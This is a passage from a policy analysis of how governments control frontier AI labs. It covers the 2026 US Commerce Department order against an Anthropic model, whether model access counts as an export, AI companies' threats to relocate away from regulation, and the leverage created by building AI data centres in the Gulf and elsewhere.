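But the licence requirement applied "until further notice", and Anthropic couldn't get a substitute for a licence from another supplier. In the earlier formula, *T* was as long as the government wanted. Anthropic would have had to keep paying for its data centres while its rivals sold newer models, and its foreign staff couldn't work with its best model.

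On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and he allowed their foreign employees and Anthropic's to use it too. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about misuse, and help in developing a voluntary standard for the industry. It also promised to provide staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

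Some of these promises extended cooperation that had existed for nearly two years, so the concessions were smaller than they look. The most important promise is also the vaguest. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If "releases" means that officials now have a say in when Anthropic launches a model, the company made a large concession.

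The order may have influenced other labs too. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day of the partial relief. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request. It had good reason to agree, having just seen a rival lose its best product overnight.

Most of the harm from the government's action fell on people outside the US government. Cyber defenders in allied countries lost a tool they had been using. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argues that the ban also angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Commerce could keep the ban in place more easily because it lost no revenue and didn't have to buy a replacement, whereas the Pentagon had to find another model. Complaints from allies and American companies may still have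 encouraged Commerce to settle.

### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis for the June order was doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes using these grounds for a licence requirement covering every foreign person as unprecedented. The order also went against Commerce's older guidance on cloud services, which companies had widely relied on.

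The central question is whether answering a prompt releases the technology behind the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a foreign lab can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is known as distillation. The essay responds that the rules exclude compiled programs from deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. It concludes that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release either.

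The comparison is helpful but not decisive. The rules explicitly exclude compiled programs but don't mention distillation, and copying a frontier model's abilities may be worth far more to a foreign government than reconstructing ordinary software. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the government's authority plausible. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

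Commerce also acted alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). If he is right, Commerce could do the same again with another letter. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that similar actions could recur.

### Why Anthropic sued in March and negotiated in June

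The government's demands in June were much easier for Anthropic to accept than those in March. In March, Hegseth wanted the company to abandon restrictions it had defended in public, and Amodei had already said it could not do so "in good conscience". In June, officials wanted a better safeguard and more information. Anthropic favours government testing, and Amodei had called for mandatory tests by outside experts two days before the order, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts.

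A lawsuit might also have taken too long. The California court suspended one designation 22 days after the Pentagon's letter, which is longer than the June ban lasted, and the D.C. Circuit had recently refused to suspend the other. Anthropic could run its business for months with the Pentagon's label, but it could not leave its best model switched off that long. Suing could also have antagonised the officials who would decide on its licences.

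Anthropic also had better evidence in March. Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", which helped its lawyers argue that he was punishing it for its opinions. Lutnick's letter contained nothing comparable.

Anthropic's two responses differed less than it may seem. It kept offering to help the military while it was suing, and in June it complained publicly that the government had overreacted to a narrow problem. Still, it called the order a misunderstanding, and it could hardly have described the Pentagon's designation that way.

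The June episode is limited evidence of how much a government can extract from a lab, because Anthropic mostly supported what it agreed to. The test would have been harder if Lutnick had demanded that Anthropic drop the restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons in exchange for the licence. Anthropic might have refused that too, but it would have been risking its main business rather than a military contract.

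### Should a government have this power?

A rule against releasing dangerous AI models is of little use if nobody can stop a release. In June a government order took one of Anthropic's frontier models off the market in about a day, and the company then improved its safeguards. Officials did not need special hardware in the chips or access to the data centres. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases, provided they use a transparent and fair process that Congress has set out in law. In *The Anthropic episode*, a response to European fears of an American "kill switch", the legal scholar Christakis thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and sees no deliberate attack on allies.

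However, the same government had just used its power to try to remove a lab's own safety limits for the Pentagon's purposes. Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a federal judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech. People who want strong government control of AI labs for the sake of safety have to consider that officials may use that control for other aims. Even in June, according to Fortune (2026), Lutnick described the two weeks of work with Anthropic as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is a broader aim than fixing a security flaw.

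R Street, a free-market think tank, worries that the government could now shut down a model whenever somebody reports a vulnerability. All software has vulnerabilities, so officials would almost always have a pretext. Anthropic argues that applying the June standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases. An official who applied the standard selectively could punish a disfavoured company and still cite a real flaw.

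Both sides could accept the power if the law limited it well enough. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein's main complaint is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. Better procedure would probably have helped in June. If Commerce had been required to give its reasons and test the claim first, it might have learned that weaker models could do the same things. But testing takes time, and a day's delay could be harmful if a flaw helped attackers. A short emergency suspension followed by a quick independent review might be a reasonable compromise.

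The Pentagon case gives some reason to doubt that procedural protections would be enough. Section 4713 already requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before designating it. Anthropic says Hegseth skipped both. The D.C. Circuit's majority treated such failures as harmless, reasoning that hearing from the company would not have changed his decision. A court could apply the same reasoning to almost any official who had made up his mind, including one deciding whether to block a model.

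## Do threats to leave work, and does moving free a lab from regulation?

Anthropic responded to the US government in 2026 with lawsuits and negotiation, and did not move. Other companies have threatened to leave a jurisdiction or signaled that they were considering it. No frontier lab is known to have moved its headquarters abroad to escape an AI rule, and no threat to leave has clearly changed such a rule by itself. Many AI rules apply to any company that sells in a jurisdiction, so a lab that moved would still have to obey them to keep its customers there.

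### What makes a threat to leave believable

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people disappointed by an organisation or a state can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. He argued that voice works better when everybody knows the speaker could leave. A lab's lobbyists may therefore get more attention from a governor who worries about losing the lab's jobs and taxes.

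A threat to leave works only if the regulator believes the company can leave and would be better off leaving than complying. The regulator also has to mind losing the company.

A company can threaten to withdraw its product from a market or to relocate. Withdrawing a product is quick and reversible, because the company only has to block users in one country. Withdrawing makes sense if complying would cost more than the company earns there. Relocating is far more expensive, and it removes only the legal duties that depend on where the company is based. If complying costs *c* a year and a share *s* of that cost continues after the move, relocating saves (1 − *s*) × *c* a year.

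Suppose a new Californian law costs Larch, the imaginary lab in San Francisco, $40 million a year, and 90 percent of that cost comes from selling to Californians. Moving would save Larch only the other 10 percent, or $4 million a year. Even if the move cost $100,000 for each of its 2,000 employees, Larch would spend $200 million and need 50 years to recover it.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's draft AI Act. Reuters (2023) reported that the draft would make companies disclose any copyrighted material used to develop systems such as ChatGPT. Altman was also worried that the Act would class OpenAI's large models as high-risk, which would have brought much heavier duties. He told Time, in remarks relayed by Quartz, that OpenAI would try to comply, but if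 it couldn't, "we'll cease operating". OpenAI's headquarters were in San Francisco, so he was threatening to withdraw a product rather than move the lab.

Two days later Altman said that OpenAI had "no plans to leave" (DW, 2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, had meanwhile said that lawmakers would not be "blackmailed by American companies". In the view of The Decoder (2023), OpenAI had never planned to hand the European market to Google. OpenAI could certainly have blocked European users, but the threat was probably weak because it never intended to. It had blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks that spring, after the data protection authority there objected to its handling of personal data. It then added the privacy notices and opt-outs that the authority wanted, which suggested that it would rather change its product than lose even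 one European country.

The Act became law in 2024. It gave general-purpose models such as OpenAI's their own set of duties and did not automatically count them as high-risk. The copyright provision became a duty to publish a summary of the training data. OpenAI had wanted something lighter than the 2023 draft, but its threat probably had little to do with the result. It had lobbied on the point since 2022, and France and Germany pressed for lighter rules late in 2023, partly to protect their own AI companies. Altman's brief removal from OpenAI that November strengthened the case for binding law, according to the lawmakers and experts in Reuters' *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023). OpenAI opened an office in Dublin within four months of threatening to leave.

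In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal Llama models in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Llama was an open-weight model that Meta gave away, so withholding it cost the company almost no revenue. A lab that sells subscriptions to Europeans would lose more revenue if it withheld its models.

### Two disputes in California

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that OpenAI had paused talks about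 expanding its San Francisco offices.

Kwon was predicting what other people might do, so he had made no threat that anyone could test. Wiener replied that the argument made no sense, because the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. He added that the technology industry had made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law and that it hadn't come true.

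Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He said it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he may well have worried about losing some. This is the closest thing on record to a success for the argument that labs will leave. But investors, smaller developers and several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill, and he might have vetoed it without any talk of departures. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, and the labs stayed.

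The second dispute, in 2025, was about OpenAI's structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to give investors ordinary shares in its business. To do so, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware that it was not misusing charitable assets. Its executives discussed leaving California as a "last-ditch" option if the state obstructed the change, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by SFist (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that $19 billion of investment was at stake. OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle that it had "no plans to leave", as quoted in Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025).

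Leaving California would have been a poor way for OpenAI to escape state oversight. Delaware's attorney general had authority over the company because it was incorporated there, and moving the head office to Texas would not have changed that. California could have argued that the charitable assets had built up in the state and that it still had a duty to protect them. A court case over that claim could have lasted longer than the investors were willing to wait.

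The two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, after OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control and to give its safety committee certain powers. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, also announced a commitment that OpenAI would remain in the state. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. The rumour may still have had some of the effect of a threat, since Bonta evidently thought a promise to stay was worth announcing. He may equally have been taking credit for something OpenAI would have done anyway.

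### Manus, a company that did move

Butterfly Effect makes Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for users. The company is much smaller than a frontier lab and has built Manus largely on other developers' models, so it had no huge stock of chips to leave behind. It should therefore have been among the AI companies most able to escape a government's control by moving.

Butterfly Effect had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It kept its core technical staff and stopped serving Chinese users, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* says the company wanted to avoid American rules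 restricting investment in Chinese AI. That part of the plan worked, and on 29 December 2025 Meta announced it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion.

The Chinese authorities let Manus leave the country without apparent objection, but ten days after its sale to Meta was announced, they began to review whether the deal broke export control law. Officials feared that other technology companies would copy Manus, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing’s long arm hangs over Meta-Manus deal*. On 27 April 2026, China's foreign investment review office prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. China had also reportedly stopped two of Manus's co-founders from travelling abroad, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

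Meta complied. Manus's earlier shareholders, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, bought the company back for $2 billion, and it resumed independent operations on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). In June, Manus was considering restructuring as a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). It has stayed in Singapore so far but now says it is building products for the Chinese market.

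Manus lost the right to choose its buyer, but it got its independence and did not suffer much. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $500 million in October from a group led by two investment firms, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Earlier press reports had put its value at $4 billion, twice what Meta paid, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026). The same article reports that the two co-founders appeared at a launch event in Singapore in September.

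Singapore could do little about this. The founders were within reach of the Chinese police and several shareholders did most of their business in China, so Beijing could put pressure on them even though the company was legally based elsewhere. A US lab that moved to Canada would have the same weakness if its leaders kept homes, families or investments in California. The comparison is imperfect because the US president's emergency powers do not extend to ordinary travel.

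China has since made such moves harder. Rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 give Beijing a comprehensive legal basis for cancelling completed deals abroad. They also forbid investors to export prohibited technology by posting technical staff overseas, giving remote guidance or organising cross-border training, according to Независен Весник's *Кина им забранува на експертите за вештачка интелигенција да ја напуштат земјата*, a Macedonian report that draws on Reuters. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) describes the rules as a way to restrict deals like Meta's purchase of Manus. Beijing is also reportedly limiting foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek (Semafor's *China tightens rules on outbound investment*).

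### Which rules would still apply after a move?

Place-based rules apply to a company because of where it does its work. Examples include a county's ban on new data centres, a state's employment law and an inspector's right to enter a building. A company escapes them by moving the work. Market-based rules apply because of where the customers are. California forbids the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even if the farm is in Iowa, and the US Supreme Court let that law stand in 2023. A pig farmer who moved from California to Iowa would still be bound by it unless he also stopped selling to Californians.

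The EU AI Act's requirements depend almost entirely on where a model is offered. The Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, and providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Providers need a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and the Act's preamble says this holds wherever the training took place. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

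The Act also exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. A lab could therefore train a model in Paris, sell it only to Americans and have few obligations under the Act, while a lab in San Francisco with French customers would have to comply in full.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer by the compute it has used to train a model, not by its location. A court would probably still require some connection to California, most obviously that the developer offers the model to people there. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers both developing a model in the state and offering one there. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state.

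Suppose Larch has more than $500 million in revenue and trains its models with more than 10^26 operations. It moves everything to Canada but keeps selling to Europeans, Californians and New Yorkers. The table shows the main duties it would still have.

| Law | What Larch would still owe from Canada | What it might escape |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for the most powerful models, risk evaluations, security measures and reports of serious incidents | Nothing |
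| SB 53 (California) | A published safety framework, a report with each new model and notice of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Protection for whistleblowers who work outside California; perhaps reports on risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A published safety framework and notice of safety incidents within 72 hours | Little, unless it stopped serving New Yorkers |

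Larch could get out of all three only by giving up the customers. A lab like Anthropic, which makes most of its sales in the US, would lose far more by doing that than it would spend on writing reports.

The main gap in market-based rules is models that a lab never sells. Anthropic already spends more on compute for training, research and internal use than on compute for its customers. If Larch kept its best model inside the company and used it to build the next one, the EU Act would impose few requirements until Larch released something. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, but California would struggle to enforce this against a Canadian company for a model that no Californian could use. Moving would therefore benefit a lab that wanted to take risks in private more than one that mainly wanted to sell its models.

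Legislators are now considering stronger measures, and whether a lab could escape them by moving will depend on the wording. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals in November 2026 for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in labs. If the law sent monitors only to offices in California, a lab could avoid them by closing those offices, but if admitting monitors were a condition of selling in California, a lab in Toronto would have to let them in too. Anthropic has asked for more regulation in its home state without hinting that it might leave. In October it told Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

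China based its treatment of Manus on the origin of the technology and the founders, even though the company had left China and no longer served Chinese users. A lab can't change where it developed its existing technology by moving or switching customers. The export controls Beijing proposed in October 2026 also depend on origin, and cover 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. They would restrict a Chinese company from transferring a model abroad or installing it on foreign servers, but would let foreigners keep using it through an app or website, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department treated even the use of Anthropic's models by foreigners as requiring an export licence.

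### Does regulatory flight happen?

Two papers from 2024 warned that strict rules on compute could drive AI work elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues warned that using compute to govern AI could encourage evasion and the building of separate supply chains, and they asked which measures would cause companies to move to escape regulation. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, wanted cloud companies to check what their largest AI customers were doing and cut off those that broke the rules. They feared that if one country did this alone, cloud companies and labs would relocate or send their workloads abroad. Some governments might encourage this, as Ireland had used low corporate taxes to attract multinational companies. But they had no estimate of how readily firms would move, and called for research on it.

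*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the fear that regulation will drive away talent and capital is exaggerated. It treats this fear as one of several arguments that industry uses against safety rules, and points out that the supposedly freer places also have rules. In China, for example, a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months.

Evidence since then suggests that work moves more easily than companies. Chinese labs are the clearest case, because they rent advanced chips abroad but have stayed in China. The Commerce Department's November rule targets this practice based on where a data centre's customers are headquartered.

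Copyright gives labs a similar reason to choose where they train. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company that makes image generators, for training on its photographs. Getty dropped that part of its claim in 2025 because it couldn't show that the training had happened in the UK. The same year, OpenAI told the British government that companies make "strategic decisions on where to train models". OpenAI was lobbying for looser copyright rules, so it had reason to stress the point, but in this case the law did reward training abroad.

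Limits on data centres may be starting to push construction out of the US. Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that local bans could delay up to 45 percent of planned American data centres. Google's parent company announced a $15 billion data centre programme in Malaysia the day after the November elections, in which several candidates had promised to halt construction. A company can't plan an investment of that size overnight, so the election did not cause it, though the growing opposition beforehand may have. Arnold Platz, who runs a Hungary-based firm that recycles AI technology, calls the trend "diversification, not an exodus". One consultant Sunnucks interviewed expects developers to try friendlier US states and federal land before they go abroad.

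President Trump, annoyed by plans to build data centres in Canada, threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that put them abroad. In *Trump doesn’t want US data centres built in Canada*, Riehl found it unclear how serious Trump was or how he would enforce it.

Whole companies sometimes leave, mostly when they are young. Chinese founders are still setting up in Singapore despite what happened to Manus, but more discreetly, according to Hindustan Times. Some use a mix of Chinese and foreign founders, and others give up Chinese subsidies and start abroad with little more than an idea. The main attraction is American capital, so escaping regulation is only part of the reason. Some companies have gone the other way, moving their holding companies from places like the Cayman Islands to mainland China, presumably to get permission to list there. Moving is much harder for a frontier lab,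 which would have to relocate thousands of people and replace a gigawatt or more of compute, than for a start-up with ten employees and no data centre.

Heim and colleagues propose that countries adopt similar rules, so that a lab has nothing to gain by moving. They suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes an international agency to align and monitor national rules based on compute. Countries that expected to profit from laxer rules would need a reason to join. Heim and colleagues therefore consider a "club" in which the US and its allies sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt the oversight rules. They warn that this could damage the American chip industry, and that it would work only while the US and its allies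 kept their lead in making chips.

Such a club would be most useful for filling the gap that market-based laws leave. The EU and California can already set conditions for models sold to their residents, whatever other countries do. They can do much less about a model that a lab in a permissive country trains and uses privately. The lab's supply of chips may be the only thing outsiders can control.

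## Does spreading compute across countries make a lab more independent?

A lab that stays in the United States can protect itself against power shortages, local construction bans and the failure of any one site by putting some of its compute in other countries. This does much less to free the lab from US government control, and it gives the host countries leverage over the lab.

Suppose Larch, the imaginary lab in San Francisco, has a fifth of its compute in a Norwegian-owned data centre and the rest in Ohio. An order to American cloud companies would affect only the compute in Ohio, so Larch could keep serving some customers while it negotiated. But Norway could now shut Larch out of the Norwegian data centre, and the US could still give orders to Larch itself, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

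### Construction in the Gulf

The largest overseas project for a frontier lab is in Abu Dhabi. The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 GW of data centres, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster. (Estimates of 1.4 GW probably include power for cooling.) G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the work in partnership with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

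The builders planned to have the first 200 MW running in 2026. In October an executive at a state AI company said work had never stopped during the war with Iran, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the 200 MW as almost finished. Later that month The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) called progress on the first phase unclear and said the later phases existed only as plans. The executive had an interest in sounding confident, and neither article describes any of the site as running.

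The campus would need a lot of electricity for a small country. The National calculates that Stargate UAE at full load would use almost three times as much as all the country's existing data centres, and that the full 5 GW campus would increase national consumption by a quarter. State companies are building a 1 GW gas plant to supply data centres, along with solar panels and batteries meant to deliver another 1 GW around the clock from 2027.

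The war has also changed the design. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, four people familiar with the plans expected a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering underground halls and air defences. The first phase stands near an air base that hosts American troops, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video naming it as a possible target. G42 told Reuters that work was going as planned.

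Saudi Arabia's programme is further behind and has more varied customers. Its main developer is Humain, which the state investment fund started in 2025. The state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49 percent of Humain on 1 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

| Project | Planned capacity | Status in late 2026 | Owner or developer | Known users |
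|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | First 200 MW near completion, by one account | G42 and partners | OpenAI, Emirati government and businesses |
| Rest of the UAE-US campus | About 4 GW | Under redesign | G42 leads | None firm |
| Humain's Saudi data centres | 3 GW by 2030, 6 GW by 2034 | AMD and Nvidia systems in service | Humain | Adobe, Saudi government and businesses |
| Oxagon, in the Saudi new city of Neom | 360 MW in the first phase | 100 MW under construction | DataVolt, with Humain | Nebius, up to 50 MW from late 2027 |

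Humain's targets look ambitious. The company wants 1.7 GW in 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), but the expansion it agreed with Nvidia in October covers at most 84 MW, or about 5 percent of that. An unnamed American client is to get 50 MW of the expansion from June 2027. The later part of the deal still needs final agreements (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). Humain has other suppliers, including AMD and Cisco, which plan up to 1 GW with it by 2030 (The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026)). Its systems already run workloads for Saudi government bodies and businesses, and Adobe is moving some regional data work to them (TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026)), but none of these useful early customers needs a gigawatt.

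### Washington's terms

The US decides who may put advanced chips in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. In July 2026 it moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries otherwise made up of NATO members and other allies, but left Saudi Arabia out (Reuters' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*). AI chips sent to the UAE still need a licence unless the recipient is on an approved list. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), the American companies on that list are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

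Anthropic is not on the list. That may be only because it had no large project in the UAE, although it was also in court against the Pentagon at the time. It could presumably still rent Emirati compute from Amazon or Google, but it would need a licence to install its own chips there.

G42's approval lasts 270 days, until early April 2027. By then, G42 must have become a "U.S. company" or applied to stay on the list. Emirati officials have indicated that they will choose the first option by making G42 mostly American-owned, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Stargate UAE would then be on Emirati soil with American chips and an American owner, which Washington could order around directly. OpenAI would gain a second source of power and capital but would be hardly any more independent of the U.S. government.

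In return for this access, the UAE fought alongside the US against Iran, agreed to cut its AI ties with China and promised to invest in American data centres. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) describes a UAE commitment to match its own AI investment with investment in the US. Licences for Nvidia and another chip maker, Cerebras, required a dollar spent in the US for every dollar spent in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. In March 2026 officials were discussing similar conditions for any company that wanted 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips in one country.

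### The rule that half the compute stay at home

A dollar-for-dollar condition keeps at least half of the combined spending in the United States. The Biden administration had tried to get the same proportion directly through its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the rule would have required American hyperscalers to keep at least 50 percent of their compute in the US, so that the largest training runs stayed there or with trusted partners. The rule would also have let eighteen close allies keep nearly free access to chips, denied access to China and other countries under arms embargoes, and imposed caps and security conditions on everyone else.

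Under the rule, a company could place up to half of its AI compute abroad, but no more than a quarter outside the US and the eighteen allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. An American cloud company that wanted to run 1 GW in the UAE would therefore have needed about 14 GW worldwide. For most companies the 7 percent limit would have mattered more than the 50 percent one, since the big American owners already keep most of their chips in the US.

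The rule applied to cloud companies and counted all their customers together. A lab that rented its compute could therefore, in principle, have used mostly its provider's foreign sites, as long as other customers used the American ones. This would have conflicted with the rule's aim of keeping frontier training in the United States. However, a large lab would have had trouble finding enough foreign capacity.

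The Trump administration never enforced the rule and has since withdrawn most of it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the administration kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. American companies can now place any share of their compute abroad if they can get any licences required for the chips.

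### Brookings' four risks

Brookings describes the risks to the US if frontier compute moved abroad. Spies or insiders could steal a model's weights, sabotage a data centre or get covert access to its systems, and an enemy could attack the buildings. A host government could use its own laws to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. If much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, the hosts could use that dependence as leverage in a diplomatic dispute.

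Physical attack is the best documented of these risks. Reuters found that Amazon's cloud services in the Gulf were still disrupted six months after the Iranian strikes on its data centres. Brookings warns that hardened buildings and air defences may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones, and that no agreement with a host country can guarantee a site's safety.

Experts' concern about the theft of model weights goes further than the public evidence. Before the 2025 Gulf deals, researchers quoted in Transformer, an AI newsletter, expected weights to be much harder for labs to protect abroad, partly because American intelligence services can investigate less there. One of them, Konstantin Pilz, added that the country housing the compute gains influence over copyright, safety rules and who may use the chips.

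Brookings doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. Its study is the first in a series and lists questions for later papers. Google's charitable arm paid for the project, and Google builds data centres in many countries, but I see no sign that this influenced the argument, which is mostly a case for caution.

A lab and the US government would weigh these risks differently. Both lose if someone steals the weights. But if a host country uses its laws to resist an American order, the US government loses influence, while the lab may be relieved.

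### Leicht's offer

Leicht bases his case for overseas expansion on that difference and sees three benefits for the allied democracies that would host the labs' compute.

Countries have three reasons to host a lab's data centres. The first is leverage. A group of countries that could take 10 percent of the world's inference compute offline could drive up prices everywhere, much as oil producers with single-digit market shares can. The second is secure access to AI. If a lab promised France its latest model and then withheld it, France could shut down the lab's data centre there. The third is tax revenue, which governments will need if AI replaces workers who now pay income tax.

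Labs would get more compute, long-term government contracts and some protection from officials like those who punished Anthropic. Leicht suggests that host countries also draw on pension funds and other public money, and offer freer copyright and data rules for training so that labs don't keep all their important work in the US. He would present the plan to Washington as investment in American companies and let Washington limit which technology could go abroad.

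The oil comparison is weak at present, because Europe has only about 6 percent of the world's compute, including both training and inference, and European governments would also be switching off machines that their own companies use. But the second benefit doesn't depend on market share, since a government that can switch off a single data centre can threaten the lab that needs it.

Spreading compute across countries could also expose a lab to conflicting demands from governments. Suppose Larch, a US lab, has a fifth of its compute in France and a contract to serve the French government. The US then orders it to cut off all foreigners, as it ordered Anthropic to do. If Larch obeys, France can shut down its French data centre for breach of contract. If it refuses, its executives risk prosecution in the US. If all its compute were in Ohio, Larch would have to satisfy only the US government.

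Leicht replies that any government can switch off a data centre, so a lab may as well avoid having all its data centres under one government. This is a good answer if governments act separately. In a French dispute over copyright, Larch would lose a fifth of its compute and keep the rest. The answer is weaker when the American government starts the dispute, because it can give orders to the whole company. Larch could at least tell officials in Washington that their order would make an American company lose a data centre, and they might listen.

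### A mine or a rented building?

The economist Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) how foreign investors lose bargaining power over time, a pattern known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a mining company builds, it can go to another country, so the government offers low taxes and other good terms. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move it. The government then raises taxes, demands a share or seizes the business, knowing that the company will tolerate a lot before abandoning its investment.

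A lab can't move a data centre's building, substation or grid connection, just as a mining company can't move a mine. A lab that relies on the site needs a year or more to replace it, which gives the host country time to add conditions.

But most of the investment is in chips and other equipment that owners replace every few years. A host country that treated the company badly would soon have outdated machines and need another supplier to replace them. For American-designed chips, it would also need the US government's approval. The company therefore regains some bargaining power with each new generation of chips, which doesn't happen with a copper mine. Research on manufacturing after Vernon similarly found that investors who kept bringing in new technology were better able to keep their terms.

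It also matters who pays for the data center. Vernon's mining companies paid for their own mines, whereas G42 leads the construction of the $30 billion Stargate UAE and OpenAI is mainly a customer. If OpenAI left, the Emirati side would have to find another tenant that could use a gigawatt. Humain seems aware of this risk, since it intends to sign up customers before it builds (EnterpriseAM).

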